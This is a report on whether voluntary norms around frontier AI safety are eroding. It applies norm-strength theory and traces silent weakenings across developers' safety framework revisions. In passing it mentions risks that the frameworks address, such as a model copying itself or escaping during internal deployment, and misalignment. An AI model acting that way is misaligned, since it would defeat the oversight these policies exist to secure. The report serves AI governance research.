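# Whether norms against dangerous AI practices are weakening, and how to tell

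## What the norms are and what weakening would mean

Norms against dangerous AI practices are shared expectations about how the companies that build the most capable AI models, and the governments that oversee them, should handle severe risks, such as models helping with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Most of these norms date from 2023 and 2024, when leading developers publicly and voluntarily promised to test powerful models for dangerous abilities before release, let outsiders test them too, publish the results, and hold back any model they could not make safe enough. It is hard to judge whether these norms have weakened, because the written record contains evidence on both sides.

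The number of safety documents has grown. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first safety framework in 2023. A safety framework is a developer's policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do about the results. By December 2025, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve developers with a framework. Some developers have more than one such document. OpenAI, for example, has both a *Frontier Governance Framework* and an older Preparedness Framework.

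Over the same period, at least one developer has taken back a central promise. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) followed in February 2026, and Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause. The norms appear to be getting stronger if measured by the number of frameworks, but collapsing if measured by that one clause. Judging whether they are weakening therefore requires specifying which norm is meant and what would count as weakening it.

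### What counts as a norm

A norm is a shared expectation about what actors of a certain kind ought to do. Scholars of international relations have studied norms the longest. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn’t a Norm?*, splits that definition into three parts: a moral sense that something ought to happen, an actor who ought to do it, and the particular action. A community has to share all three, and they have to be specific enough for its members to identify a violator.

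A habit differs from a norm in that it carries no sense of "ought." Jurkovich's example is that American adults drink coffee in the morning, and nobody shames the ones who don't. Similarly, AI developers tend to launch a new model with a chart of its benchmark scores. A company that left the chart out might puzzle its customers, but few people would accuse it of wrongdoing. The distinction matters because companies can follow a practice before they promise to. KTVZ's July 2023 news report *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* noted that most of the companies then making promises to the White House already ran internal red-teaming, that is, deliberate attempts to make their own models misbehave. Testing is therefore weak evidence that a company feels obliged to test.

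A moral principle is an "ought" that doesn't specify who must act. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) affirms that people should design, develop, deploy and use AI safely. Nobody can violate that statement, because it doesn't make anyone in particular responsible. The declaration later gives developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. Here the principle begins to become a norm, because it has an actor and the outline of an action.

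Laws also differ from norms, because a state can enforce them whether or not the people they bind agree with them. California's Senate Bill 53, quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Laws and norms often exist together, but a law can exist without a matching norm. Jurkovich (2019), in *What Is . . . and Isn’t . . . a Norm?*, observes that international law makes states responsible for their people's right to food, but that this does not establish a norm that good states ought to feed their people. In AI, voluntary promises have mostly come first and statutes later. The norms are now harder to judge from what developers do, since a developer may keep testing because a statute requires it, long after its peers have stopped caring whether it does.

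### The founding promises

The earliest joint text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a set of commitments that several companies made that July. They agreed to internal and external red-teaming for all major public releases of new models covered by the commitments, with particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyber capabilities, and a model's capacity to copy itself. They also agreed to publish a report on each significant release, including the safety evaluations they had run. KTVZ reported that this was the first time all the companies had committed to letting outside experts test their systems before release.

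The companies limited the commitments to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with examples that included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If that means the frontier of July 2023, the commitments cover practically every flagship model released since. If the frontier moves as new models come out, they don't cover a model that only matches its rivals. The companies also set no end date, intending the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force.

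Anthropic's framework, effective 19 September 2023, added the idea of stopping. It rests on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for pathogens, and specified stricter security and testing for each. The third level covers models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that show early signs of being able to replicate on their own. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay releases whenever it could build models faster than it could meet the safety requirements for their level. The company credited the approach to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the evaluation group now called METR. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023). It graded the risk remaining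 after safeguards as low, medium, high or critical, and committed to deploy only models at medium or below and to continue developing only those at high or below.

Governments acted between the releases of these two frameworks. At the start of November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the Bletchley Declaration. The next day, a smaller group that did not include China met ten AI companies and company divisions to discuss testing. In the session's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participating governments recognised that they had a growing role in making sure frontier models are externally evaluated before and after deployment. The UK government presented this as a move away from letting companies alone decide whether their models were safe.

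The fullest promise is the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which sixteen companies signed on 21 May 2024, including Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each also agreed to assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment, and to set thresholds above which it would consider a model's severe risks intolerable. It would continue to develop or deploy a model only if it judged that the remaining risk stayed below those thresholds. If no mitigation could achieve that, the signatories committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to tell the public how they were carrying out these commitments, except where doing so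 would increase risk or give away commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit.

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes David Zapolsky of Amazon, one of the signatories, who called the commitments in many ways the culmination of "a multi-year effort to establish global norms". The signatories also said that their approaches might change as the science developed, and that they would publicly explain any changes and the reasons for them. Anthropic had given a similar warning about its own policy the year before. Revising a policy therefore doesn't break a promise by itself, but a company that signed at Seoul would break one if it revised its policy without giving its reasons publicly.

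### Five norms rather than one

These texts contain at least five expectations, and treating them as a single set of "AI safety norms" is a mistake. The table gives the earliest founding text for each expectation and the main gap in its wording.

| Practice | Who ought to do it | First written in | Gap in the early wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | The developer | White House commitments, July 2023 | Only models above the "current industry frontier" |
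| Admit external testers | The developer gives access; governments see that evaluations happen | White House commitments, July 2023, for outside experts; Bletchley testing statement, November 2023, for governments | No fixed terms of access |
| Publish the results | The developer | White House commitments, July 2023 | The developer judges what it can responsibly disclose |
| Stop at a capability threshold | The developer | Anthropic's framework, September 2023 | The developer sets the threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it |
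| Test before internal deployment | The developer | Anthropic's framework, September 2023, in part | Most other founding texts do not mention it |

Developers usually publish their safety test results in a system card, which some companies call a model card, released with the model. A developer could publish longer system cards while giving outside testers less time with the model, or invite more testers while quietly raising the threshold at which it would stop. An overall verdict of "stronger" or "weaker" would hide these changes.

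External testing, meaning testing by a government institute or an independent evaluator, involves two duties. The developer must give testers access, and a government must make sure that competent testers use it. At Bletchley, the governments stated only their own duty clearly. If external testing declines, the fault may lie with a company that refuses access or with a government that has lost interest, and the two need different remedies.

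Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often well before the public sees it. It has the weakest basis in written texts of the five. The White House commitments refer to public releases. OpenAI's 2023 framework defined deployment as release "for external impact", so its deployment limit did not cover in-house use, although its separate limit on further development could cover the most dangerous models. At Seoul, the companies promised to assess risk across a model's whole life but did not name internal use. Anthropic came closest, though one company's wording is far from a shared expectation. A table heading listed its deployment measures as required for "internal/external use", and the risks it wanted to contain included a model escaping on its own during internal use.

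### What it would mean for a norm to weaken

A norm's strength is how widely and firmly the relevant actors hold the expectation. Erosion is a lasting fall in that strength, whereas a breach is conduct that falls short of a norm or a published commitment. Finnemore and Sikkink insist on keeping norm strength separate from behaviour. If behaviour defined the norm, nobody could ask whether the norm affected behaviour.

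Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of a norm in how people justify their actions. The United States went on using land mines in South Korea in the 1990s, but it kept explaining why it had to. Without an emerging norm against mines, they argue, it would have had nothing to explain. By the same reasoning, a developer that releases a model without a system card and then apologises, or cites a deadline, still treats publishing one as an obligation. The norm is weaker if developers stop making excuses for such releases and no one complains, even if most developers still publish system cards. When everyone complies, though, people may say nothing because the norm has become too obvious to mention.

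How much a breach or a withdrawn promise matters also depends on how established the norm was. Finnemore and Sikkink describe a life cycle with three stages. In the first, emergence, committed advocates try to persuade a critical mass of actors. If they succeed, the norm reaches a tipping point, though many norms never do. The second stage is a cascade, in which others adopt the norm through imitation, pressure to conform and concern for their reputation. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it. Among states, norms have rarely tipped before about a third had adopted them. Twenty countries gave women the vote between 1848 and 1930, and about forty-eight more did so in the following twenty years. It also matters which actors adopt a norm, because without certain ones it cannot achieve its purpose.

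The emergence stage is easy to identify for AI norms, and ARC Evals and Anthropic were among the advocates. Sixteen companies signed at once in Seoul, which looks like the start of a cascade, but signing a voluntary promise is much easier than changing suffrage law. The critical actors are presumably the few developers at the frontier, so if one of them withdrew, that could matter more than several new signatures from companies well behind it. The norms are not yet internalised, because developers are still rewriting them.

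A norm can weaken only if it was once strong, and there are reasons to doubt that all five ever were. The oldest of the joint promises was barely three years old in October 2026. Ten months after the Seoul deadline, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve companies that had published a framework, including ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories. The Seoul promise covered halting both development and deployment. Nine of the twelve frameworks contained conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development, but only six had both. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found the commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept them. That is a serious defect under Jurkovich's definition, which requires a norm to have an identifiable violator.

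The choice of starting date can also determine whether norms appear to have weakened. Almost any commitment still in place counts as progress if the baseline is early 2023, before any of these promises existed. An assessor who starts from May 2024, a high point for promises, will find decline much more easily. It seems fairer to set a separate baseline for each practice, using what developers did at the time as well as what they signed. The baseline for testing before release is fairly solid, since the practice was already common when the companies promised it. The baseline for stopping at a threshold consists of strongly worded promises that few developers had yet had to act on. Internal deployment has hardly any baseline. A developer that uses an untested model in-house today may be doing something dangerous, but this is poor evidence that norms have weakened, because most developers had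 not promised in 2023 and 2024 to test models before using them internally.

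## Choosing indicators of norm strength

The most obvious measure of a norm's strength is how often developers break it. Breaches leave dates and documents, so two people counting them should reach similar totals. But scholars who study norms between states generally refuse to rely on that count. *Things We Lost in the Fire* (Deitelhoff and Zimmermann 2013) explains why, using the international ban on torture. If the United States breaks the ban but defends its conduct as a valid exception, or if other states condemn the breach, the episode might even strengthen the ban. A violator who hides or excuses a breach still treats the rule as binding, as the United States did when it made excuses for keeping land mines.

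Perfect compliance can also mislead about a norm's strength. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that states comply with treaties at high rates because the treaties require what those states would have done anyway (summarised in Baker 2023, *To Bomb or Not To Bomb*, a thesis on the norm against bombing civilians to break their morale). A developer might likewise publish its safety tests only because large customers want to read them, and stop once those customers lose interest.

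Breach counts still matter somewhat. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann accept that constant non-compliance destroys a norm over time, because the actors it binds stop trusting one another to keep it. They consider a norm stable while those actors still describe breaches as breaches and mostly comply. For AI the count is also crude, because each developer releases so few frontier models. If a company releases four in a year, one missing system card lowers its compliance rate from 100 to 75 per cent. The count is worth keeping only alongside a record of how the company explained each breach and how others reacted.

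### Concordance and institutionalisation

*Conceptualizing and assessing norm strength in International Relations* (Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon, 2021) treats a norm as stronger the more widely actors share the expectations that go with its underlying principle. It measures this with two indicators. Concordance is the degree to which actors affirm the norm and object when someone breaks it. Institutionalisation is the degree to which the norm has a place in laws, policies and bodies that apply it. Each indicator has three levels. Baker reproduces them in full, and the table gives a condensed version.

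| Level | Concordance | Institutionalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | International organisations and campaign groups rarely mention the norm; violations pass without comment | At most, lawyers can infer the norm from existing law; organisations promote or monitor it sporadically or not at all |
| Moderate | Regular positive mentions; some organisations back the norm; criticism of violations is inconsistent | Courts may affirm the norm, or a treaty may contain it without wide ratification; organisations formally promote it |
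| High | Frequent positive mentions; the relevant organisations back the norm strongly; organisations and states strongly criticise violations | A treaty states the norm explicitly and most eligible states have ratified it; organisations promote it and also monitor compliance or punish violations |

Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon applied the measure to two norms about how societies should deal with past atrocities. They concluded that legal accountability, which became a norm in the early 1990s, is now strong, while truth-seeking emerged later and remains weak. By this measure, a norm would count as eroding if it fell to a lower level and stayed there. The measure does not include the compliance rate.

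Baker applied the scale to a century of bombing and found that the norm weakened and recovered more than once but never disappeared. Enforcement best explained these changes, but the enforcement that mattered did not come from the leading power, which often weakened the norm. This suggests that the leading AI developer's behavior should not be treated as the norm itself.

The scale has two drawbacks. As Baker describes it, a norm is strong when both indicators are high and weak when both are low, which leaves open the mixed cases, such as a testing statute that outlives developers' support for the norm. Stimmer (2025), in *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation*, also objects that Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon let the researcher decide what counts as a violation, although the actors are often arguing about that. Stimmer's other complaint, that Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon pay too little attention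 to states, seems overstated because the scale counts states' criticism of violations.

### Breadth of support

A norm's endorsements can be frequent and warm but all come from the same sort of actor. Simmons and Jo (2019), in *Measuring Norms and Normative Contestation*, therefore look at how varied the supporters are. They study international criminal law, which holds individuals responsible for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. They examine what both primary addressees (states) and secondary addressees (non-state actors such as rebel groups, campaigners and the general public) believe, say and do.

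The approach changes how some evidence is interpreted. In 2014, 58 states co-sponsored a resolution to refer the war in Syria to the International Criminal Court. That is a respectable number, but nearly 70 per cent of them were European, which Simmons and Jo take as a hint of weakness. But they give weight to support from actors with a reason to resist. Of roughly 300 rebel groups active between 1980 and 2015, about 60 had made some commitment to humanitarian law, even though keeping it could mean giving up a military advantage.

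Simmons and Jo compare a norm's supporters to an investment portfolio. If the same shock affects every supporter, they may all abandon the norm together, whereas varied supporters are unlikely to find it too burdensome at the same time. This is a serious worry for AI norms because the companies that signed at Seoul, though from several continents, had similar commercial interests. A rival's sudden lead could tempt all of them to shorten their testing at once. Support from governments, independent evaluators, insurers and the companies' own staff would protect the norm better than signatures from a few more developers.

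Simmons and Jo consider a norm fragile when a diverse set of actors challenges both its core and its application, and robust when challengers are few and its supporters defend it vigorously. After 2001, for example, the United States pressed other countries to sign agreements never to surrender Americans to the International Criminal Court. Simmons and Jo cite Judith Kelley's finding that countries that had joined the court and had a strong rule of law tended to refuse, even though they risked angering the United States. They agree with Richard Price, an earlier scholar, that no particular number of supporters makes a norm secure.

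### Disputes over application and over validity

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann focus mainly on what people are arguing about. They distinguish disputes over application (whether a norm covers a situation and what it requires there) from disputes over validity (whether anyone should uphold the norm at all). No drafter can foresee every case, so disputes over application are normal and can make a norm more precise, whereas disputes over validity tend to weaken it.

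A dispute over how to apply a norm can help the norm by clarifying its scope. One example is the responsibility to protect, the principle that states must shield their populations from mass atrocities and that other states must step in if they fail. After a cyclone struck Myanmar and its government turned away foreign aid, the French foreign minister Bernard Kouchner called for the principle to apply. Other states disagreed, and the argument made it clear that the principle does not cover natural disasters unless the government is itself responsible for massive harm. A contrasting case is the ban on commercial whaling, which the International Whaling Commission adopted in 1982. Commercial whaling had stopped by the end of the decade, but the dispute later shifted from how to apply the ban to whether it was justified, and Deitelhoff and Zimmermann see that shift as a threat to the ban's survival.

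In *International Norm Disputes* (2023), Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues found the same pattern across six cases, including privateering and the transatlantic slave trade. They added the condition that a dispute over application must not become permanent. In AI, two developers arguing over whether a minor update needs its own system card are disputing application. A developer that argues nobody should publish dangerous-capability results, because they only help attackers, is disputing validity.

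The line is harder to draw than these examples suggest. A developer might say that publishing one particular biological result would help attackers, which could be a reasonable exception or the start of a case against publishing anything. Stimmer objects that the researcher has to decide what the norm's core is before deciding whether anyone has attacked it. She separates the reason an actor gives, which she calls a frame, from the action the actor says should follow, which she calls a claim. Disputes can then end in four ways:

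- Actors agree on both the reason and the action, which makes the norm clearer.
- They agree on the reason but not the action, which still limits what anyone can plausibly do.
- They agree on the action but not the reason, which is unstable, because nobody knows what to expect next time.
- They agree on neither, which weakens the norm most if it lasts.

Two developers might both leave test results out of a system card, one to avoid helping attackers and the other because it thinks publication is pointless. Their matching conduct doesn't show that they follow a shared rule. Stimmer would look for erosion in a loss of precision or scope. But a norm that has narrowed can still be stronger than before if important actors who used to reject it now accept it.

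Orchard and Wiener (2023), in *Norms and Norm Contestation*, go further in defending disputes. They quote Wiener's earlier claim that "only a contested norm can ever be a good norm". They also point out that some disagreement is inadvertent, because each actor believes everyone else reads the norm the same way. Some apparent breaches of the early AI promises are probably inadvertent disagreements too, because the promises were so loosely worded.

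These approaches can lead to opposite conclusions about the same events. For example, several governments might pass laws requiring developers to publish safety tests, while the developers begin to say openly that publication is useless. Judged by institutionalisation, the norm would be getting stronger. Simmons and Jo would want to know who else shares the developers' view. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann would see that the dispute was turning to the norm's validity and expect the norm to weaken, even though its legal text had never been stronger.

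### The ladder of violator responses

Violators rarely say that a norm is worthless. *Rhetorical Adaptation and Resistance to International Norms* (Dixon, 2017) identifies four ways they use a norm's own content to resist pressure or make a violation look smaller: disregard, avoidance, interpretation and signalling. It traces a sequence of these through six decades of Turkey's official account of the Armenian genocide. Because a violator's position can change this much, one press statement is not enough to judge that position.

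Stimmer describes covert exceptionalism, a tactic in which an actor affirms a norm while hiding conduct that contradicts it. President George W. Bush repeatedly said the United States did not torture, without saying which treatment of detainees he was ruling out. Actors also claim exceptions openly. When the United States recognised Kosovo's independence, its ambassador to the United Nations said the case would not set a precedent.

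Put in order of how much of the norm the violator leaves standing, the responses form a ladder. The examples are hypothetical.

1. Denial: the developer claims to have run tests that it did not run.
2. Excuse: it admits that the system card is missing and blames a deadline.
3. Special exception: it says that this release was unlike any other and sets no precedent.
4. Reinterpretation: it says that a "preview" is not a release, so it owed nobody a system card.
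5. Open rejection: it says that developers have no duty to publish safety tests.

Denial is at the bottom of the ladder because people who deny breaking the norm still have a reason to hide it. The ladder ranks damage to the norm, not danger to the public, so a low rank doesn't mean denial is harmless. False claims about testing could be more dangerous than an honest refusal to test.

The audience's reaction to a challenge matters as much as how far the challenge goes. In 2001, most states openly or tacitly accepted the American view that self-defence allowed military action against a state that willingly harboured terrorists who had already attacked. Stimmer concludes that this acceptance lowered the bar for using force. In 2002, the Bush administration argued for a right to attack Iraq preventively, but France and others rejected the argument, and the administration replaced it with one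 based on an existing Security Council resolution. A modest reinterpretation can therefore change a norm more than a bolder challenge if it is widely accepted and the bolder one is rejected.

### The torture ban after 2001

Researchers' choice of indicators has produced disagreements. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (Lesch and Zimmermann 2025) notes that different concepts of a norm's robustness have often led to competing conclusions. The ban on torture is an example. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States tortured suspected terrorists and reinterpreted its legal obligations so that it could call the policy lawful (Schmidt and Sikkink 2019, *Breaking the Ban*).

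Ryder McKeown concluded that the norm against torture had eroded, using public argument as his indicator. According to Duck of Minerva's *death to norms* (2012), he thought the Bush administration had both violated the norm and campaigned against it, much as activists had campaigned against landmines, except that it recast a humanitarian issue as a security one. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann quote him as holding that any public challenge to a norm reduces its salience somewhat, even if its defenders restore much of it. On that assumption, the norm must have weakened regardless of what other states did next.

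Schmidt and Sikkink used four indicators: concordance, third-party reactions to violations, compliance and implementation. They concluded that American policy did not affect global human rights trends but did shape the behaviour of states that helped the United States to torture, especially those without strong domestic legal structures.

Lesch's *From Norm Violations to Norm Development* examines how international institutions respond to violations and finds that violations can lead to a norm's development. The UN Committee against Torture found that Israel and the United States had breached the ban on torture through their interrogation of terrorism suspects. Lesch reports that the committee's General Comment No. 2 then reinforced and clarified that the ban is absolute. Stimmer adds that the United States largely abandoned its contested interpretations of the ban once criticism grew.

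The torture ban therefore weakened if judged by public challenges to it, held if judged by global trends, and grew stronger if judged by official interpretation. Schmidt and Sikkink's answer seems the most useful, because they looked for damage where it was most likely to occur. A worldwide average can hide a change in a few accomplice states, and a committee's interpretation of the ban doesn't show whether interrogators follow it. Similarly, an average across twenty AI developers could hide the few that follow a leading developer's bad example.

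### An indicator sheet for AI

The sheet below adapts these measures to AI developers and the governments that oversee them. The first four rows mainly concern concordance and the last two institutionalisation. Each row pairs signs that actors treat a breach as wrong with signs that they treat it as normal.

| Indicator | What condemnation looks like | What acceptance looks like | Where to find the evidence |
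|---|---|---|---|
| Developer statements | The developer admits the breach, apologises or asks for a one-off exception | It calls the practice unnecessary or stops mentioning it | System cards, safety frameworks, press statements, testimony |
| Developer conduct | It repairs the breach and complies at the next release | It repeats the breach | Release dates set against the dates of system cards |
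| Peer reaction | Rivals, staff and evaluators criticise the breach by name | They know about it and say nothing, or copy it | Public posts, open letters, rivals' next releases |
| Government conduct | Officials demand an explanation or withhold contracts | They praise the release or call the practice a burden | Hearings, ministers' statements, purchasing terms |
| Written rules | Companies or legislators close the gap that allowed the breach | They narrow or delete the duty | Dated versions of frameworks, codes and statutes |
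| Enforcement | A regulator investigates, fines or orders publication | It has the power to act on a known breach and does not | Regulators' notices, court filings, settlements |

An assessor should fill in one sheet for each norm and note who is speaking in every row, in keeping with Simmons and Jo. The assessor should also record whether each dispute is about the norm's application or its validity, and where each violator falls on the ladder. Silence should be recorded as acceptance only if the silent party probably knew about the breach.

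One example is the norm that developers should publish safety test results when they release a model. The scores use three levels loosely adapted from Ben-Josef Hirsch and Dixon's scale. This report's author chose them to illustrate the method, and they are not findings.

| Indicator | Mid-2024 (author's illustration) | Late 2026 (author's illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer statements | High: joint White House promise to report on significant releases | High: more developers have written safety policies |
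| Developer conduct | Moderate: common for flagship models, uneven in depth | Moderate: still common, with some cards late or missing |
| Peer reaction | Low: rivals seldom comment on one another's cards | Moderate: criticism occurs, but inconsistently |
| Government conduct | Moderate: governments broker promises without binding anyone | Moderate: California has legislated, while other governments vary |
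| Written rules | Low: the joint promises are voluntary | Moderate: Senate Bill 53 makes disclosure duties law in one state |
| Enforcement | Low: no regulator stands behind the promises | Low: California can enforce its law, but a higher score would need completed cases |

On these scores the norm has become somewhat stronger, because peer reaction and written rules have each risen from low to moderate. The peer-reaction scores are the least certain, since they depend on a full record of who knew about each late or missing card and who objected. If most objections turned out to come from campaigners and few from rival developers, the late-2026 score would return to low.

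Adding up the rows can hide a weakening norm. If low counts as zero, moderate as one and high as two, the norm scores four in mid-2024 and six in late 2026. But if developers had largely stopped publishing by late 2026 and their rivals had stayed silent, conduct and peer reaction would both score zero. The total would then be four, the same as in mid-2024, even though only the developers' promises and a statute would remain.

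## Comparing successive versions of written commitments

An assessor filling in the "written rules" row of the indicator sheet needs the old versions of a developer's safety framework as well as the current one, because a promise that looks firm today may have been firmer a year ago. Most published reviews score a framework as it stood on one date. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) follows individual promises from one version to the next for the twelve developers that published frameworks after the Seoul summit. It also measures how much of each revision a reader could have learned from the developer's own changelog or announcement. One person could repeat the method for a single company with two versions of its framework and a spreadsheet.

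### Tracing each promise

Comparing versions starts with collecting all of them. Zhu took the version lists from the developers' own pages, then from announcement posts and Internet Archive captures, and never assumed that a version existed because the numbering skipped one. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*, for example, gives the dates of four versions between May 2024 and April 2026. Independent archives can help check these lists. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* still records the date and main contents of a version that DeepMind has since replaced twice. But Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance document, so outsiders can't check its public changelog against them.

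Announcements need saving too, since developers edit them. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) introduced version 3.0 of DeepMind's framework in September 2025, but the page is now marked "Updated April 17, 2026", the day DeepMind released version 3.1. Someone who saved only the later page can't be sure what it said in September 2025.

The next step is to split each version into commitments. Zhu counts any statement that commits the developer to a practice, whether the wording is as strong as "must" or as weak as "may". A present-tense statement such as "we test our models" counts as a firm promise, because policy documents usually state standing rules that way. Descriptions of risks and reports of past tests don't count.

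The assessor then looks for each commitment's counterpart in the next version. Section numbers are a poor guide because commitments can move between sections. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* treated machine-learning research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) in separate sections, and version 3.1 put the capability levels for both under one heading. An assessor who matched by number would think DeepMind had deleted commitments it had only moved. Zhu matches by subject instead and gives each commitment one of six codes: retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added.

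Microsoft weakened its promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. The February 2026 version promises a discussion at least every twelve months. In version 3.0 of its framework, Anthropic removed its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It also took its promises about security audits out of the framework, but a looser version of them remains in the compliance document. Zhu codes this second change as relocation, though an assessor who searched only the framework would have mistaken it for removal.

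Only material changes count towards the results. A change is material if it alters at least one of the following:

- the scope of the commitment
- the threshold or event that triggers it
- who has to act
- how strongly the wording binds the developer
- what the developer discloses
- what must happen after a given test result

Rewording that leaves a commitment equally strong is not material. Zhu treats a list that follows "including" as part of the promise, so dropping an item is material, but treats a list that follows "for example" as only an illustration. If a commitment gets stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu codes it as weakened. With these 54 mixed cases, the share of weakenings is 75 per cent; without them, it would be 70 per cent.

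### How much the developer reveals

For each material change, Zhu asks whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account names the commitment, or a recognisable group of commitments, but doesn't give the direction or substance of the change, the change is partly announced. Otherwise it is silent. Microsoft's change to less frequent discussions counts as partly announced because its changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence" but not that reviews would become less frequent.

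An assessor has to decide which sources count as a developer's account of a revision before criticizing the developer for not mentioning a change. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article from the time of the Claude 4 Opus release, later needed a clarification on this point. Anthropic's version-history page did not highlight a change to one of its early commitments, but the page linked to a redline, a copy of the document with every edit marked, that did show it. Zhu counts anything the developer published about the revision and excludes employees' personal posts.

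There are two versions of the silent revision rate, depending on how partly announced changes are treated:

- Strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ material changes

OpenAI's revision of its Preparedness Framework shows how they work. OpenAI had called the Beta version of December 2023 a "living document", so readers could expect changes. Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) followed on 15 April 2025 with a twelve-item changelog. The announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised "stronger requirements" for reducing risks sufficiently. Zhu found 42 material changes, of which 18 were announced, 14 partly announced and 10 silent:

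- Strict rate = (10 + 14) ÷ 42 = 24 ÷ 42 = 0.57
- Lenient rate = 10 ÷ 42 = 0.24

With so few changes, the estimates are imprecise. The 95 per cent intervals run from 0.42 to 0.71 for the strict rate and from 0.13 to 0.39 for the lenient one.

OpenAI's changelog discloses some unflattering changes, including that OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. It does not mention other changes. In the Beta, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for testing, but version 2 retains only a clause on third-party evaluation that leaves the choice to OpenAI. A new footnote also says that models adapted from one below the "High" capability threshold, for instance by fine-tuning (further training for a particular use), will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

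Outside readers noticed some of these changes without a formal method. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote (Fortune, 2025). The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* said the changelog was incomplete and advised readers not to rely on it.

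*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new version "totally inadequate" but "clearly better" than the old, partly because it gives prominent attention to misalignment during internal deployment. Zhu coded 30 of OpenAI's commitments as weakened, only 2 as strengthened and 10 as new. Both judgements could be right, because a framework can become better organised and cover a neglected danger while most of its older commitments weaken.

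### Results across the developers

Zhu traced twelve revisions by seven developers. The table combines xAI's four revisions, none of which came with a description of the changes. The "weakened" column includes commitments that a developer deleted or moved.

| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
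| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | no account | no account |

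In the eight revisions with an account, 252 of 392 material changes were silent by the strict measure (64 per cent, 95 per cent interval 59 to 69), and 118 were silent by the lenient measure (30 per cent, 26 to 35). For the 134 changes that were silent only by the strict measure, roughly a third of the total, the developer pointed to the right part of the document but did not say what had changed there.

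Most changes to existing commitments weakened them. Zhu reports that 230 of 306 traced changes did so, or 75 per cent (70 to 80). The rows in the table add up to 307 because Zhu's main results table lists 24 traced changes for DeepMind's version 3.0, while another lists 23. The percentage rounds to 75 with either total.

Weakenings were also silent more often than strengthenings, at 70 per cent against 52 per cent on the strict measure. Zhu considers two explanations. One is that people who write changelogs may record only the changes they meant to make, but that wouldn't explain why they overlook weakenings more often. The other, which fits the pattern better, is that organisations may advertise their formal commitments and say less about loosening them. Zhu still doesn't infer intent, since the writers may simply be keen on the new measures.

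The evidence for this second pattern is weaker than the 18-point gap on the strict measure suggests. The gap almost disappears on the lenient measure, by which 33 per cent of weakenings and 30 per cent of strengthenings were silent. Developers were about as likely to mention the subject of a weakening as that of a strengthening, but less likely to make the direction of the change clear. The strict gap also falls to about 9 points if DeepMind's version 3.1 is excluded. All six of that version's weakenings were silent by the strict measure, compared with two of its ten strengthenings.

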